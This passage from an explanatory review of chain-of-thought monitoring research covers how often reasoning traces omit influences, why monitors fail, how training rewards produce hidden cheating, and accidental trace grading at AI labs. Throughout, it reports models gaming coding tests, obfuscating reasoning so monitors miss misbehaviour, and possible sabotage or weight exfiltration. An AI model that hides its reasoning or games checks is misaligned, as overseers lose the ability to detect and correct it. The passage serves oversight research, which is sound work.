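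| 3.m | The property needs at least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it | The model has to work on the significance of age for at least m tokens in a row |

Cheating on a coding task can fall under Level 1. The model may need a long trace to understand the task and realise that it can't solve it honestly. Hard-coding the expected test results might then take no further planning, so the decision to cheat need not appear in the trace. A supervisor who knew only that the task was difficult could expect too much of the monitor.

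Bürger and colleagues place all earlier demonstrations of failure at Level 0 and say the experiments by Emmons and colleagues very probably reached Level 3.m. Bürger and colleagues hypothesise that traces become monitorable at Level 3.m when m is large enough, provided training hasn't pushed the model to hide its reasoning and the text is still legible. Even then, a model could in principle write unrelated words while it worked on the property internally. The chains of facts used by Duzan and Cooper Stickland seem to come close to Level 3.m, and a monitor missed about half of those shifts, though some may not have depended on the chain at all.

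### Measuring what the trace leaves out

To test Levels 0 and 1, Bürger and colleagues estimate how often an attribute must have influenced an answer, then compare this with how often the trace presents it as an influence. They run the model many times on a prompt that includes the attribute, such as the patient's sex, and many times on the same prompt without it. Let p₁₁ be the share of runs that give the target answer when the attribute is present and the model writes a trace, and p₀₁ the share when the attribute is absent and the model writes a trace. The excess fraction, a quantity borrowed from epidemiology, is

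R = max(0, p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁.

The reasoning behind it is that the model can reach the target answer in a share p₀₁ of runs without any help from the attribute. Bürger and colleagues assume that when the attribute is present, the model still reaches the answer without its help in no more than that share of runs. The attribute must then have influenced the rest. The monitorability score is

M = min(1, articulation rate / R),

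where the articulation rate is the share of target answers whose traces present the attribute as an influence.

Suppose the model gives the right diagnosis in 600 of 1,000 runs that state the patient's sex and in 420 of 1,000 runs that don't. Then p₁₁ = 0.60, p₀₁ = 0.42, and

R = (0.60 − 0.42) / 0.60 = 0.30.

Sex must have influenced at least 180 of the 600 correct answers. If only 18 of the 600 traces describe it as an influence, the articulation rate is 0.03 and M = 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10. At most a tenth of the influenced answers therefore have a trace that describes the influence.

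R is a lower bound on the true share, which can be much higher. A model might rely on a laboratory value every time it sees one, yet reach the right diagnosis from other evidence half the time when the value is missing. R would then be 0.5, although the value influenced every answer. A score below 1 is therefore evidence of a failure, but the traces may be incomplete even when the score is 1.

For Level 1, Bürger and colleagues also make the model answer immediately, without a trace, and count a case only if the probability of the target answer is then below 0.01. This rules out cases where the model already had the answer and wrote the trace to justify it. At both levels, they require the attribute to raise the rate of target answers by more than 8 percentage points, because a tiny effect would be hard to measure and might only tip a close decision.

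### Failures when the trace is necessary

Few tasks meet these conditions. A task has to be too hard for the model to solve without a reasoning trace, and it needs enough possible answers that guessing rarely works. Bürger and colleagues used diagnoses of thyroid disease, a larger set of synthetic medical cases, and a task in which the model guesses an athlete's Olympic sport from a physical profile. The thyroid task has ten possible conditions and 22 attributes per patient. Their main results are for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

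Another language model judged whether each trace used an attribute in its reasoning. Models often copy out all of a patient's details before they begin, so merely mentioning an attribute didn't count. The judge agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of the time, depending on the task.

On the thyroid task, patient sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a trace. A field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never cited either as an influence, and both scores were close to zero. The percentages are averages over only the cases where the attribute had a large enough effect to qualify, not over every patient in the dataset. In the synthetic medical cases, age and sex also scored well below 1. Two other attributes scored below 1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

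These failures can't be rationalisations of an answer the model had before it wrote the trace. They could still belong only to Level 1, if the model worked through the laboratory values in writing and added the effect of sex at the very end. To check, the researchers took traces the model had written without the attribute and found the point where it settled on an answer. They kept the text and the model's stored activations for it unchanged, inserted the attribute into the prompt, and had the model answer at once.

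If the model could add the attribute's influence at the end, this should have changed the answer about as much as including the attribute from the start. It changed the answer only about 7% as much for patient sex and about 14% as much for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the model's computation while it wrote, which places these failures at Level 2. Zaman and Srivastava found something similar in their faithfulness experiments, where a hint affected the answer through a trace that never mentioned it.

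The experiments don't show what happened during that computation. The attribute may have biased many steps slightly, or the model may have reasoned about it without writing it down. Bürger and colleagues also suggest that the model may have used it implicitly, for instance by applying the normal range of a laboratory value for women without saying so. A doctor might consider that trace adequate, but a monitor looking for the influence of sex would miss it.

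A model could do perfectly on this score by calling every attribute influential. Guan and colleagues guard against this by including the true negative rate. Bürger and colleagues leave it out because they have no reliable examples of an attribute that had no influence. An attribute that didn't lead to the target answer may have pushed the model towards a different one. If they used runs without the attribute as negative examples, a monitor could do well just by checking whether the trace repeats it. Bürger and colleagues also have to assume that an attribute with a sizeable effect is one of the key factors that a monitorable trace should mention.

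Diagnosing thyroid disease is a benign stand-in for the behaviour safety researchers worry about, and nobody has yet measured which level of necessity real sabotage or deception would reach. The experiments took about 5,000 hours on specialised chips, which limited them to open models of at most 31 billion parameters. The results describe sets of traces and can't identify a failure in any single trace. In the worked example, sex influenced at least 180 of the 600 correct answers, but the experiment can't show which ones, because the model samples its words at random and any one answer might have been the same without that attribute.

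## Why evidence for one property does not establish another

The thyroid experiments by Bürger and colleagues show that a model can depend on its trace and still leave out of it what a monitor is meant to detect. Li and colleagues argue more generally that evidence for one property of a trace doesn't establish another. They describe a chain from the model's internal computation to the trace, then to the answer, and finally to a monitor's verdict. Four properties concern different parts of that chain.

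| Property | Core question | Main evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer see any reasoning? | Whether a trace is available | The developer hides or compresses the relevant reasoning |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the internal computation? | Probes, and causal tests where possible | The trace is unsupported, incomplete or written after the fact |
| Monitorability | Can a monitor detect the target property? | Accuracy on held-out cases, compared with a baseline | The information is there, but the monitor can't make use of it |
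| Localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism? | Patching, searches for directions, circuit tests | The computation is spread out, or the method can't detect it |

A successful probe is not enough to show that a behaviour is localizable. Researchers also have to find a site or direction in the model where intervening changes the behaviour predictably.

### A monitor that failed with good information

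In the security experiment, the reasoning model DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each analysis identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data, or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Simple classifiers given only the text did about as well as the probes. This weakens the result, because the researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its own earlier text, so a probe could succeed just by detecting what that text said. In 170 of the 200 cases, the text was the explanation after the reasoning block, not the trace itself.

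The researchers therefore also tested for a causal effect. They held the model's activations at their average value along the direction the vulnerability probe had learned while the model read the code and wrote a new analysis. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. In 13 of the 27 cases where the original analysis had identified a vulnerability, the new one did not.

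This suggests that the direction matters, but the statistical evidence is borderline. The p-values were 0.051 for the verdicts and 0.034 for the missing identifications, with no correction for multiple tests. The researchers could read a verdict from both versions in only 36 of the 59 cases, so they couldn't compare verdicts in the other 23. Li and colleagues call the result causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, but don't claim it validates the traces.

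The jury of three OpenAI models did badly on the same task, even with the reference answer. Its verdict on DeepSeek-14B's analysis matched the human label in 42% of the 59 held-out cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched in 53%. Across DeepSeek-14B and two other reasoning models, human reviewers judged 34 analyses incorrect, and the jury marked only four of those as incorrect.

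DeepSeek-14B made one of its mistakes about a C program that joins two copies of a string. C marks the end of a string with a null character. The model wrote that a null character inside the string would make the program reserve too little memory, so the copies would overflow it. All three jurors accepted this claim.

Suppose the data is "cat", a null character, then "dog". The function `strlen` stops at the null and counts three letters, so the program reserves 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 bytes. The copying functions, `strcpy` and `strcat`, also stop at that null, so they write "cat" twice and add one null at the end, which takes exactly 7 bytes. The analysis sounds reasonable because `strlen` does ignore "dog", and a reader has to know where `strcpy` and `strcat` stop to see the error.

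The jury's task was to judge whether an analysis was right, which doesn't depend on whether the trace reports the model's actual computation. Its failure is therefore no evidence that the traces were unfaithful. Two human reviewers did better with the same material. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with each other at 0.56, while the jury agreed with either of them at about 0.15. The weak point was the monitor, but a developer who thought the traces were unfaithful might train the model to write longer ones instead of improving the monitor.

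The held-out set deliberately over-represents cases that the monitor gets wrong, so the 42% does not estimate how such a jury would normally perform. The result also depends on the jury and the question. When Li and colleagues asked only whether an analysis was fully correct, the same jury scored 66% against the 53% baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A jury with models from three companies scored 71% (p = 0.033), although one member gave usable votes in only 15 of the 59 cases.

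### A monitor that succeeded without explaining the behaviour

The second experiment added false cues to factual questions. On one question, DeepSeek-14B correctly answered that a passage by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured an option about trade routes, the model switched to that option. It didn't switch when the prompt said the user believed the same option.

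GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, correctly classified all 22 cases as changed or unchanged. But it had the answer key, and in this set every changed case ended in the hinted wrong answer and every unchanged case in the correct one. A rule that compares the final answer with the key also classifies all 22 correctly. The test shows that the behaviour is detectable, but not that the trace helped to detect it.

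Li and colleagues then tried seven times to locate the cue's effect in the model using activation patching. At a site that specifically carries the cue's influence, the patch should restore more of the model's preference for the correct answer in changed cases than in similar unchanged ones. A scan across layers and token positions found candidate sites, but these failed when patched together and when tested on held-out cases. The traces mentioned the cue in 73% of the selected cases. Without a known site, the researchers couldn't check whether those mentions reflected how the cue had worked.

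The susceptibility may be spread through the network, or the methods may have been too weak to find it. The scan covered only six layers and the last 24 token positions before the answer, so it could have missed an influence that acted earlier, while the model was writing its trace. The restoration score is also hard to compare between the two groups, because the effect it is measured against varies in size from case to case.

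Other researchers have had more success with similar behaviour. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave models trivia questions with a note that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. They averaged the difference in activations between prompts with and without the note, which gave a direction v, and removed it from each activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

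where v has length 1. In three families of open models, this cut agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing a direction fitted to endorsements by the user cut it by at most 11. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, also report that they could steer a model away from deferring to experts, using a direction based on the difference between a professor's writing style and a high-school student's.

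These experiments make it more likely that the failed search was due to weak methods, but they don't settle the question because they used different models, cues and interventions. Kumar and Chopra generally chose the layer and strength that gave the largest effect, which probably inflates their figures. In a fourth model, Gemma-4, their direction tracked whether an endorsement was present, but removing the direction hardly changed the answers. They also cite a medical study by Joswin and colleagues in which activation differences from single questions reproduced many of the switched answers, while a direction averaged over questions had little effect. Whether researchers find a compact mechanism seems to depend a lot on the model and the task.

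### The licensing statement

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a model through its trace should attach a short "licensing statement". The statement lists the property, the access tier and the material examined, and marks each link that the claim needs as supported, unsupported or assumed. The conclusion is licensed if all links are supported, conditionally licensed if some are only assumed and none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

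One example is a university that audits a tutoring assistant based on DeepSeek-14B for deference to false authority. It wants both records that show how the assistant reached its answers and a monitor that detects influenced answers. The authority experiment supports only part of what the university wants.

| Link | Status | Reason | What the university may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to trace | Tested, unsupported | Traces often mention the cue, but no test connects the mention to the computation | Not licensed: showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer |
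| Trace to answer | Assumed | Nobody has edited or shortened the traces to see whether the answers change | Conditionally licensed: treating the answer as based on the stated reasoning |
| Trace and answer to monitor | Tested, supported | The monitor was right in 22 of 22 cases | Licensed: flagging influenced answers in similar cases |

"Unsupported" includes inconclusive results, so the first row doesn't mean that the traces are unfaithful. Under this statement, the university can't use the monitor's perfect score as a reason to trust the traces. But the statement's labels are crude. The third link is labelled "supported" based on 22 cases, which the researchers had chosen for their response to patching, and a monitor that had access to the answer key. The full template includes the baseline and the method of selecting cases, so a careful reader could spot these problems, but it doesn't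 set a minimum amount of evidence for calling a link "supported".

### What a trace contains and what a monitor can use

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give a mathematical account of some of these gaps. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output, and Y the property that the monitor has to predict, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the trace reveals about the property to someone who already knows the prompt. If δ is the gain in accuracy from reading the trace as well as the prompt, then for the best possible monitor

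0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

A trace that reveals nothing about the property can't help any monitor. It may still reveal a lot about the output, because

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

Suppose a model cheats on half its programs and, independently, uses long variable names in half of them. If its trace shows only whether the names are long, it gives one bit of information about the output and none about the cheating, so the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1. When a task needs a trace, the left-hand side must be above zero, but the first term on the right can still be zero, so necessity doesn't guarantee monitorability. It also doesn't guarantee that the steps are right. Puduppully and colleagues point out that a monitor can read a necessary trace and still see the wrong derivation.

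Real monitors also fall short of the best possible one. Anwar and colleagues show that the shortfall in accuracy is at most √(2ε), where ε is no more than the sum of two errors. The first, the information gap, is how far the output the monitor predicts from the prompt and trace differs from what the model would do. The second, the elicitation error, is how badly the monitor judges the property even when it knows the output. Li and colleagues' jury could read the final answer, so its failure looks like elicitation error, which a more capable monitor or a better prompt might reduce. If a model wrote in a private code, the information gap would matter more, and the best monitor might be a copy of the same model.

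The theory assumes that the property depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt. This assumption holds for cheating but not for the reason behind an answer, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to whether a patient's sex influenced a diagnosis.

Anwar and colleagues also trained models of 7 billion parameters on three tasks that each allowed a shortcut, such as a maths task that accepted any negative number. When rewarded only for passing the task, the models on two of the tasks learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then take the shortcut, and the monitor's accuracy fell sharply. The researchers then added a reward for traces that made the output following them more probable than other traces for the same prompt did. This kept the monitor accurate on the maths and coding tasks, even when training also rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor. On the coding task, the added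 reward raised the completeness of the traces from 1.67 to 2.60 out of 4. Their readability was close to 4 with or without this reward, so readability did not show how much the traces left out.

On the third task, translating mathematics into a formal language, the information in the trace was only weakly related to the monitor's accuracy. Models could also try to earn the reward by repeating the answer in the trace. When the researchers told a larger model that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces that gave the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, although a judge flagged only about 1% as deliberate attempts to exploit the reward.

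### The case for a link

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from the opposite position, that a trace is useful for monitoring only if it is faithful. They want information to travel from the prompt P through the trace C to the answer A, with no shortcut from prompt to answer, and they set three requirements:

- Sufficiency: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
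- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer. This is weaker than needing a trace to do the task, since a model may use a trace that it could have managed without.

A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the trace violates completeness, and it also leaves a monitor with little to find.

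Jia and colleagues tested the link by changing how models learn. Their most consistent method keeps the rewards the same, but only the token positions in the trace contribute directly to the weight updates. On a code-repair task, a model could pass the visible tests by using a table of expected answers. Under standard training, the model often did this, but the plan almost never appeared in its trace. With the new method, it still cheated, but the plan appeared much more often. In another experiment, they trained a model on maths without hints and then gave it wrong ones. It followed them about as often as a model with standard training, but when it followed a hint, the hint appeared in its trace about 90% of the time.

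This is good evidence that a change in training can improve both properties at once, at least in models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. It doesn't show that researchers can measure one and infer the other. One of Jia and colleagues' measures of necessity ranked two models in the opposite order from how often they acknowledged a hint. Another of their training methods, also designed to block the shortcut from prompt to answer, left cheating on code repair as well hidden as before. They counted disclosures mainly by matching text patterns, whereas a working monitor also has to avoid false alarms.

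Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied training for brevity, which had a different effect. It lowered faithfulness in most settings but largely preserved monitorability. Across their 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in how consistently the model answered (0.87) than with the change in the trace's length (0.46). A trace can still mention a misleading cue when the model's answers are inconsistent, so whether faithfulness and monitorability rise or fall together depends on what the training changes.

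## What happens when training rewards the look of the reasoning

Training for brevity shortens a trace regardless of its content. A developer could also base the reward on the content, for example by lowering it whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat. Training would then favour both honest attempts and dishonest attempts whose traces give no sign of cheating, because the monitor flags neither. Researchers call a trace obfuscated when it no longer shows misbehaviour that still takes place.

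### A monitor in the reward

Suppose a model is learning to repair programs. It earns a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests and the monitor doesn't flag the attempt, and 0 otherwise. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and cheating always passes. The monitor flags 90% of the attempts whose traces mention cheating and none of the others. At the start, 60% of attempts are honest, 38% cheat and say so in the trace, and 2% cheat without mentioning it.

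A simple model of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by eʳ in every round, where r is that kind's average reward, and then rescales the shares to total 100%. When the reward includes the monitor's verdict, r is 0.4 for honest attempts, 0.1 for visible cheating and 1 for hidden cheating. If the developer rewards only passing the tests, r is also 1 for visible cheating.

| | At the start | After five rounds, verdict in the reward | After five rounds, verdict left out |
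|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 60% | 55% | 7% |
| Cheating, visible in the trace | 38% | 8% | 88% |
| Cheating, no sign in the trace | 2% | 37% | 5% |
| Attempts the monitor flags | 34% | 7% | 80% |

When the reward includes the monitor's verdict, flags fall from 34% to 7% while cheating rises from 40% to 45%, so the drop in flags could be mistaken for success. When the reward leaves the verdict out, the model cheats far more often, in 93% of attempts. But the monitor flags most of those attempts, so the developer can see that the tests are easy to cheat and repair them.

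The result depends on the starting conditions. If all the cheating had been visible at the start, five rounds of training with the verdict in the reward would have raised the honest share from 60% to 87%, as the developer intended. If honest attempts always passed the tests, hidden cheating would have reached only 3%. Grading the trace does the most damage when the model seldom succeeds honestly and sometimes cheats without mentioning it. Real training is less predictable than this calculation, since a model can pick up behaviour it never showed at the start.

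### Direct pressure

Training puts direct pressure on a trace when the reward depends on the trace itself. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration of the danger in 2025. Models could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving if training penalised "bad thoughts" in the trace, according to the summary in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Korbak and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that a monitor reading traces can catch more misbehaviour than one that sees only a model's actions. Because models might hide their thinking, Baker and colleagues proposed that developers train only against monitors that see the output but not the trace. A developer who follows this advice loses any good behaviour that training against a trace monitor would have produced, but keeps a trace that is still worth reading.

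Obfuscation can arise without a monitor in the reward, although their study encouraged the view that it is a response to one. In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, it arose on two of the three tasks when the reward covered only the task. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward increased obfuscation on all three, and the information in the trace fell along with the monitor's accuracy. A drop in monitorability therefore doesn't prove that somebody graded the traces, although grading them can make the drop larger.

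Some direct pressure on the trace helps. Anwar and colleagues kept the monitor accurate on two tasks by rewarding informative traces. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* sorts rewards into "aligned", "orthogonal" and "in-conflict" to help predict their effect on monitoring. In one of its experiments, a model has to track a state through a series of coin flips. A length penalty conflicts with this task because the model needs to write down its intermediate results. The model resorts to abbreviations, and a reader can no longer be certain what it is reasoning about.

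The same idea applies to the program-repair example. If honest attempts always pass the tests, a model can satisfy both the tests and the monitor by being honest. If honest attempts usually fail, the tests reward cheating while the monitor penalises any mention of it, so hidden cheating is the most reliable way to satisfy both. To predict the effect of grading traces, a developer therefore needs to know how often the model can succeed honestly, as well as what the grader penalises.

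Developers may have good reasons to shape the reasoning. Process supervision bases the reward on the steps of a trace as well as the result, such as whether each step is valid or the text avoids offensive content. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could make traces less faithful, but they also think it could make models reason more safely and help people supervise work whose results are hard to evaluate. They think a developer could justify using it if it greatly improved a model's alignment and only slightly reduced its monitorability.

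### Indirect pressure

Training can put indirect pressure on the trace even when the grader never reads it. Korbak and colleagues give several examples. A developer may train final answers to score well with a preference model, which predicts what people will like. Because the same weights produce the trace, this training can change it too. People who see traces while rating answers may also let the traces affect their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings then carries the effect into training where the grader sees only answers.

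Fixing the problems that monitoring finds can have a subtler effect. When a trace shows a model cheating on a test, developers fix the test and train again, but they leave unfixed the tests on which the model cheated without saying so. Over many training runs, this may select for cheating that doesn't show in the trace, even though no single run rewards keeping it out. In the program-repair example, the developer who left the verdict out would face this risk after repairing the tests.

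*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* tests the advice to grade only outputs and finds that this can still produce obfuscated traces in two ways. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise to writing safe-looking traces too. Second, because each token depends on the text before it, a safe-looking trace can make a safe answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the trace.

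A simple example illustrates the second effect. Suppose half of a model's traces look safe, and a safe answer follows 90% of those traces but only 60% of the others. Out of 100 attempts, 75 end in a safe answer, 45 of them after a safe-looking trace and 30 after another kind. If only safe answers earn a reward, 60% of the rewarded attempts (45 of 75) have a safe-looking trace. Training will therefore raise the share of safe-looking traces above 50%, even though the grader never saw any traces.

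*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* also presents a remedy for each effect. The remedies improved monitorability in two of the three settings, with task performance as good as or better than under ordinary training. So grading only the output removes one source of pressure, but a developer still has to check what happens to the traces.

Training on text about monitors could also have an indirect effect if a model learns from it that people read traces. Korbak and colleagues list this kind of awareness as something that might lead future models to hide their reasoning. The closest measurement comes from a study that told models about monitoring in a prompt, rather than training them on such text. The study, covered in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, asked models to follow instructions about their traces, such as answering a genetics question without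 writing the word "chromosome". Telling models that somebody was monitoring them raised their success rate by at most four percentage points.

### How much pressure does it take?

Success rates in that study ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models scored below 10%. The models followed similar instructions about their final answers far more often. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut their control over the trace by more than a factor of ten. Such limited control is encouraging, because a model that can't keep one word out of its trace would probably struggle to conceal a plan on purpose. But training can change what a model writes without any deliberate control by the model, as in the worked example, where hidden cheating spread because it earned more reward.

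Other results are encouraging too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the frontier scale of the time did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. An Anthropic study on the reading list in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is titled *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*. These findings may not hold for newer models. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers attribute the decline in transparency from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra partly to training methods.

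Nobody seems to have compared direct and indirect pressure on the same frontier model. The closest thing to an estimate is a guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. He thinks Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because Anthropic has in effect trained against the chain of thought.

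Greenblatt doesn't think the cases where Anthropic graded traces by accident are the main cause. He points out that thinking and output aren't sharply separated in Anthropic's models, which sometimes think in the output, where ordinary training penalises anything that looks bad. The examples used to teach a model to reason, before reinforcement learning begins, may also show models leaving out some of their reasoning. If he is right, the pressure has probably changed how readily the models write down reasoning when the task doesn't require it, and has had less effect on reasoning they have to write down to do the task.

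### Policies on grading traces

OpenAI has opposed grading traces since its first reasoning models. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* quotes an early statement by the company that "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". It also quotes a December 2024 paper in which OpenAI researchers write that they avoided direct pressure on traces during reinforcement learning. OpenAI followed the same policy when it trained its open-weight gpt-oss models. Puduppully and colleagues describe the published recipes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 in similar terms. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and correctly formatted output, and did not grade the content of the reasoning.

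A trace that nobody has trained to look good can contain things a company wouldn't want to publish. OpenAI warns that the gpt-oss traces may include made-up content and language that breaks its safety policies, and advises developers not to show them to users unfiltered. This gives companies another reason to hide raw traces, besides preventing distillation. If customers could read them, complaints and bad publicity might push companies to clean them up through training.

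The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, makes this argument in its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), and declines to recommend public disclosure for that reason. The brief asks developers not to train traces to "look nice", all else being equal, but this is a default they can override. It also allows that future research might favour process supervision even if that somewhat reduces monitorability.

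A policy like this only works if the software implements it correctly. A large training run uses many environments, and the grader in any one of them may receive the full transcript by mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that this happened.

### Traces graded by accident

Redwood Research collected three incidents from Anthropic's documents. A technical error exposed reasoning traces to the reward function in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. The third incident, with Opus 4, seems to have resulted from unclear priorities about whether to avoid grading traces at all. Redwood doesn't take the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's risk report relies little on monitorability.

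Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have found the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the graders. If 8% of inputs contain a trace, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is only about 1%, so a developer needs another method. One option is to change only the trace in a transcript and see whether the reward changes. Software could run this check on many transcripts.

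The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of this pressure. OpenAI then ran a new automated check on its past training and found the same kind of mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, every Instant model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

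Redwood Research saw a draft of the disclosure and published an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence that this did little harm. Access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. The models' monitorability, on the tests that Guan and colleagues developed, also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on monitorability, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

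The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these measurements to detect. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the graded attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its traces and its monitorability score stayed the same.

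In this scenario, the penalty affects 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Even this small share comes to 150 million tokens in a run of ten trillion, a size the review considers possible. OpenAI hasn't published the actual size of the run, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how small the share needs to be.

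OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded traces, and all but one exposed more samples to grading than the accidents had. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the traces sounded, did not change substantially. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties but suspected that rare admissions of bad goals might respond to training at a different rate. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the accidental grading had suppressed such admissions.

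Even then, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a damaging action. The developer would mainly have lost a warning about the model's goals. Later models that learn from its output might also leave their goals out of their reasoning. The reviewer thinks this effect on later models and the indirect effects of grading outputs could plausibly do more harm than the accidents, and warns critics against concentrating too much on direct grading.

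How reassuring the evidence is depends on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found the post reasonable if its gaps have innocent explanations, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade readers. OpenAI answered some of the reviewer's questions by adding information to the post. It could also help by publishing how much the trace changed the rewards relative to their normal variation, because outsiders could then estimate the pressure without knowing everything about the run.

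OpenAI kept its policy after the incident and said it was improving its procedures. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Repeated evaluations can reveal a large decline in monitorability early enough to return to an earlier version of the model, but they could miss the rare omissions that worried the reviewer.

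### Would a probe do better?

It would be unfair to compare a trace that training has altered with a probe that nobody has trained against. The program-repair example also applies to probes. If a probe on the model's activations flagged 90% of one kind of cheating and missed another kind, the table would be the same. Redwood Research warns that training against either traces or interpretability tools sacrifices much of their value for monitoring.

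There is much less experimental evidence on probes than on traces. FAR.AI, a research organisation, has studied training with lie detectors, which can be probes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites this work by a title stating that such detectors "can either induce honesty or evasion". Both outcomes are also possible in the worked example, depending on how well honest behaviour is rewarded and how much dishonesty the detector misses.

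Probes may still have an advantage after training has made the existing monitors unreliable. A linear probe measures a single direction in the activations. If training changes how the model represents cheating, the old probe may stop detecting it while the information remains in other directions, where a newly trained probe could find it. No monitor, however capable, can find the information in a trace that no longer contains it. But training a new probe takes labelled examples of the misbehaviour, which are hard to collect once the old monitors have stopped finding any.

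Probes can also influence training even when they aren't part of the reward. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI monitors its frontier training runs, first with activation probes and then with models that read the reasoning and tool use. If a developer changes the training whenever a probe raises an alarm, it may gradually select for models that don't set off the probe, just as repairing tests after reading traces may select for hidden cheating. One safeguard is to keep some probes and trace monitors out of every training decision and use them only to check the finished model.

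## The argument that monitorability is contingent and fragile

Grading traces is only one of the changes that could stop trace monitoring from working. Korbak and colleagues list several others, and their case for monitoring is also a warning that it may not last. Their argument has four premises:

1. On sufficiently hard tasks, a Transformer has to write down intermediate results, and by default people can understand what it writes.
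2. Models also tend to write down reasoning that they could have done without writing.
3. Both facts depend on how developers build and train models today.
4. Developers may change either, often for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

They conclude that developers should measure monitorability, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The first premise follows from how information travels through a Transformer. It supports a claim about safety only if the most serious harms need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for sabotage, or for a model that secretly copies its own weights to another machine. But they call it an open question, since a model trusted with high-stakes work might do damage without much planning. They also accept that a long trace may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning, which Bürger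 and colleagues later demonstrated on medical tasks.

The second premise probably explains many of monitoring's successes. Models have written "Let's hack" before cheating, though they hardly needed to write it down. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of this success is due to models needing to write out their reasoning and how much is due to habit. The difference matters because a model that writes out its reasoning from habit can reveal misbehaviour, but a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety if the model could have done the harmful reasoning in its activations.

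A model's need to write out its reasoning depends mainly on its architecture, while its habit of doing so, and of using ordinary language, depends mainly on its training. A new architecture could therefore remove the need but leave the habit intact for a time, and a new training method could remove the habit even though the need remains.

### Contingent, fragile and imperfect

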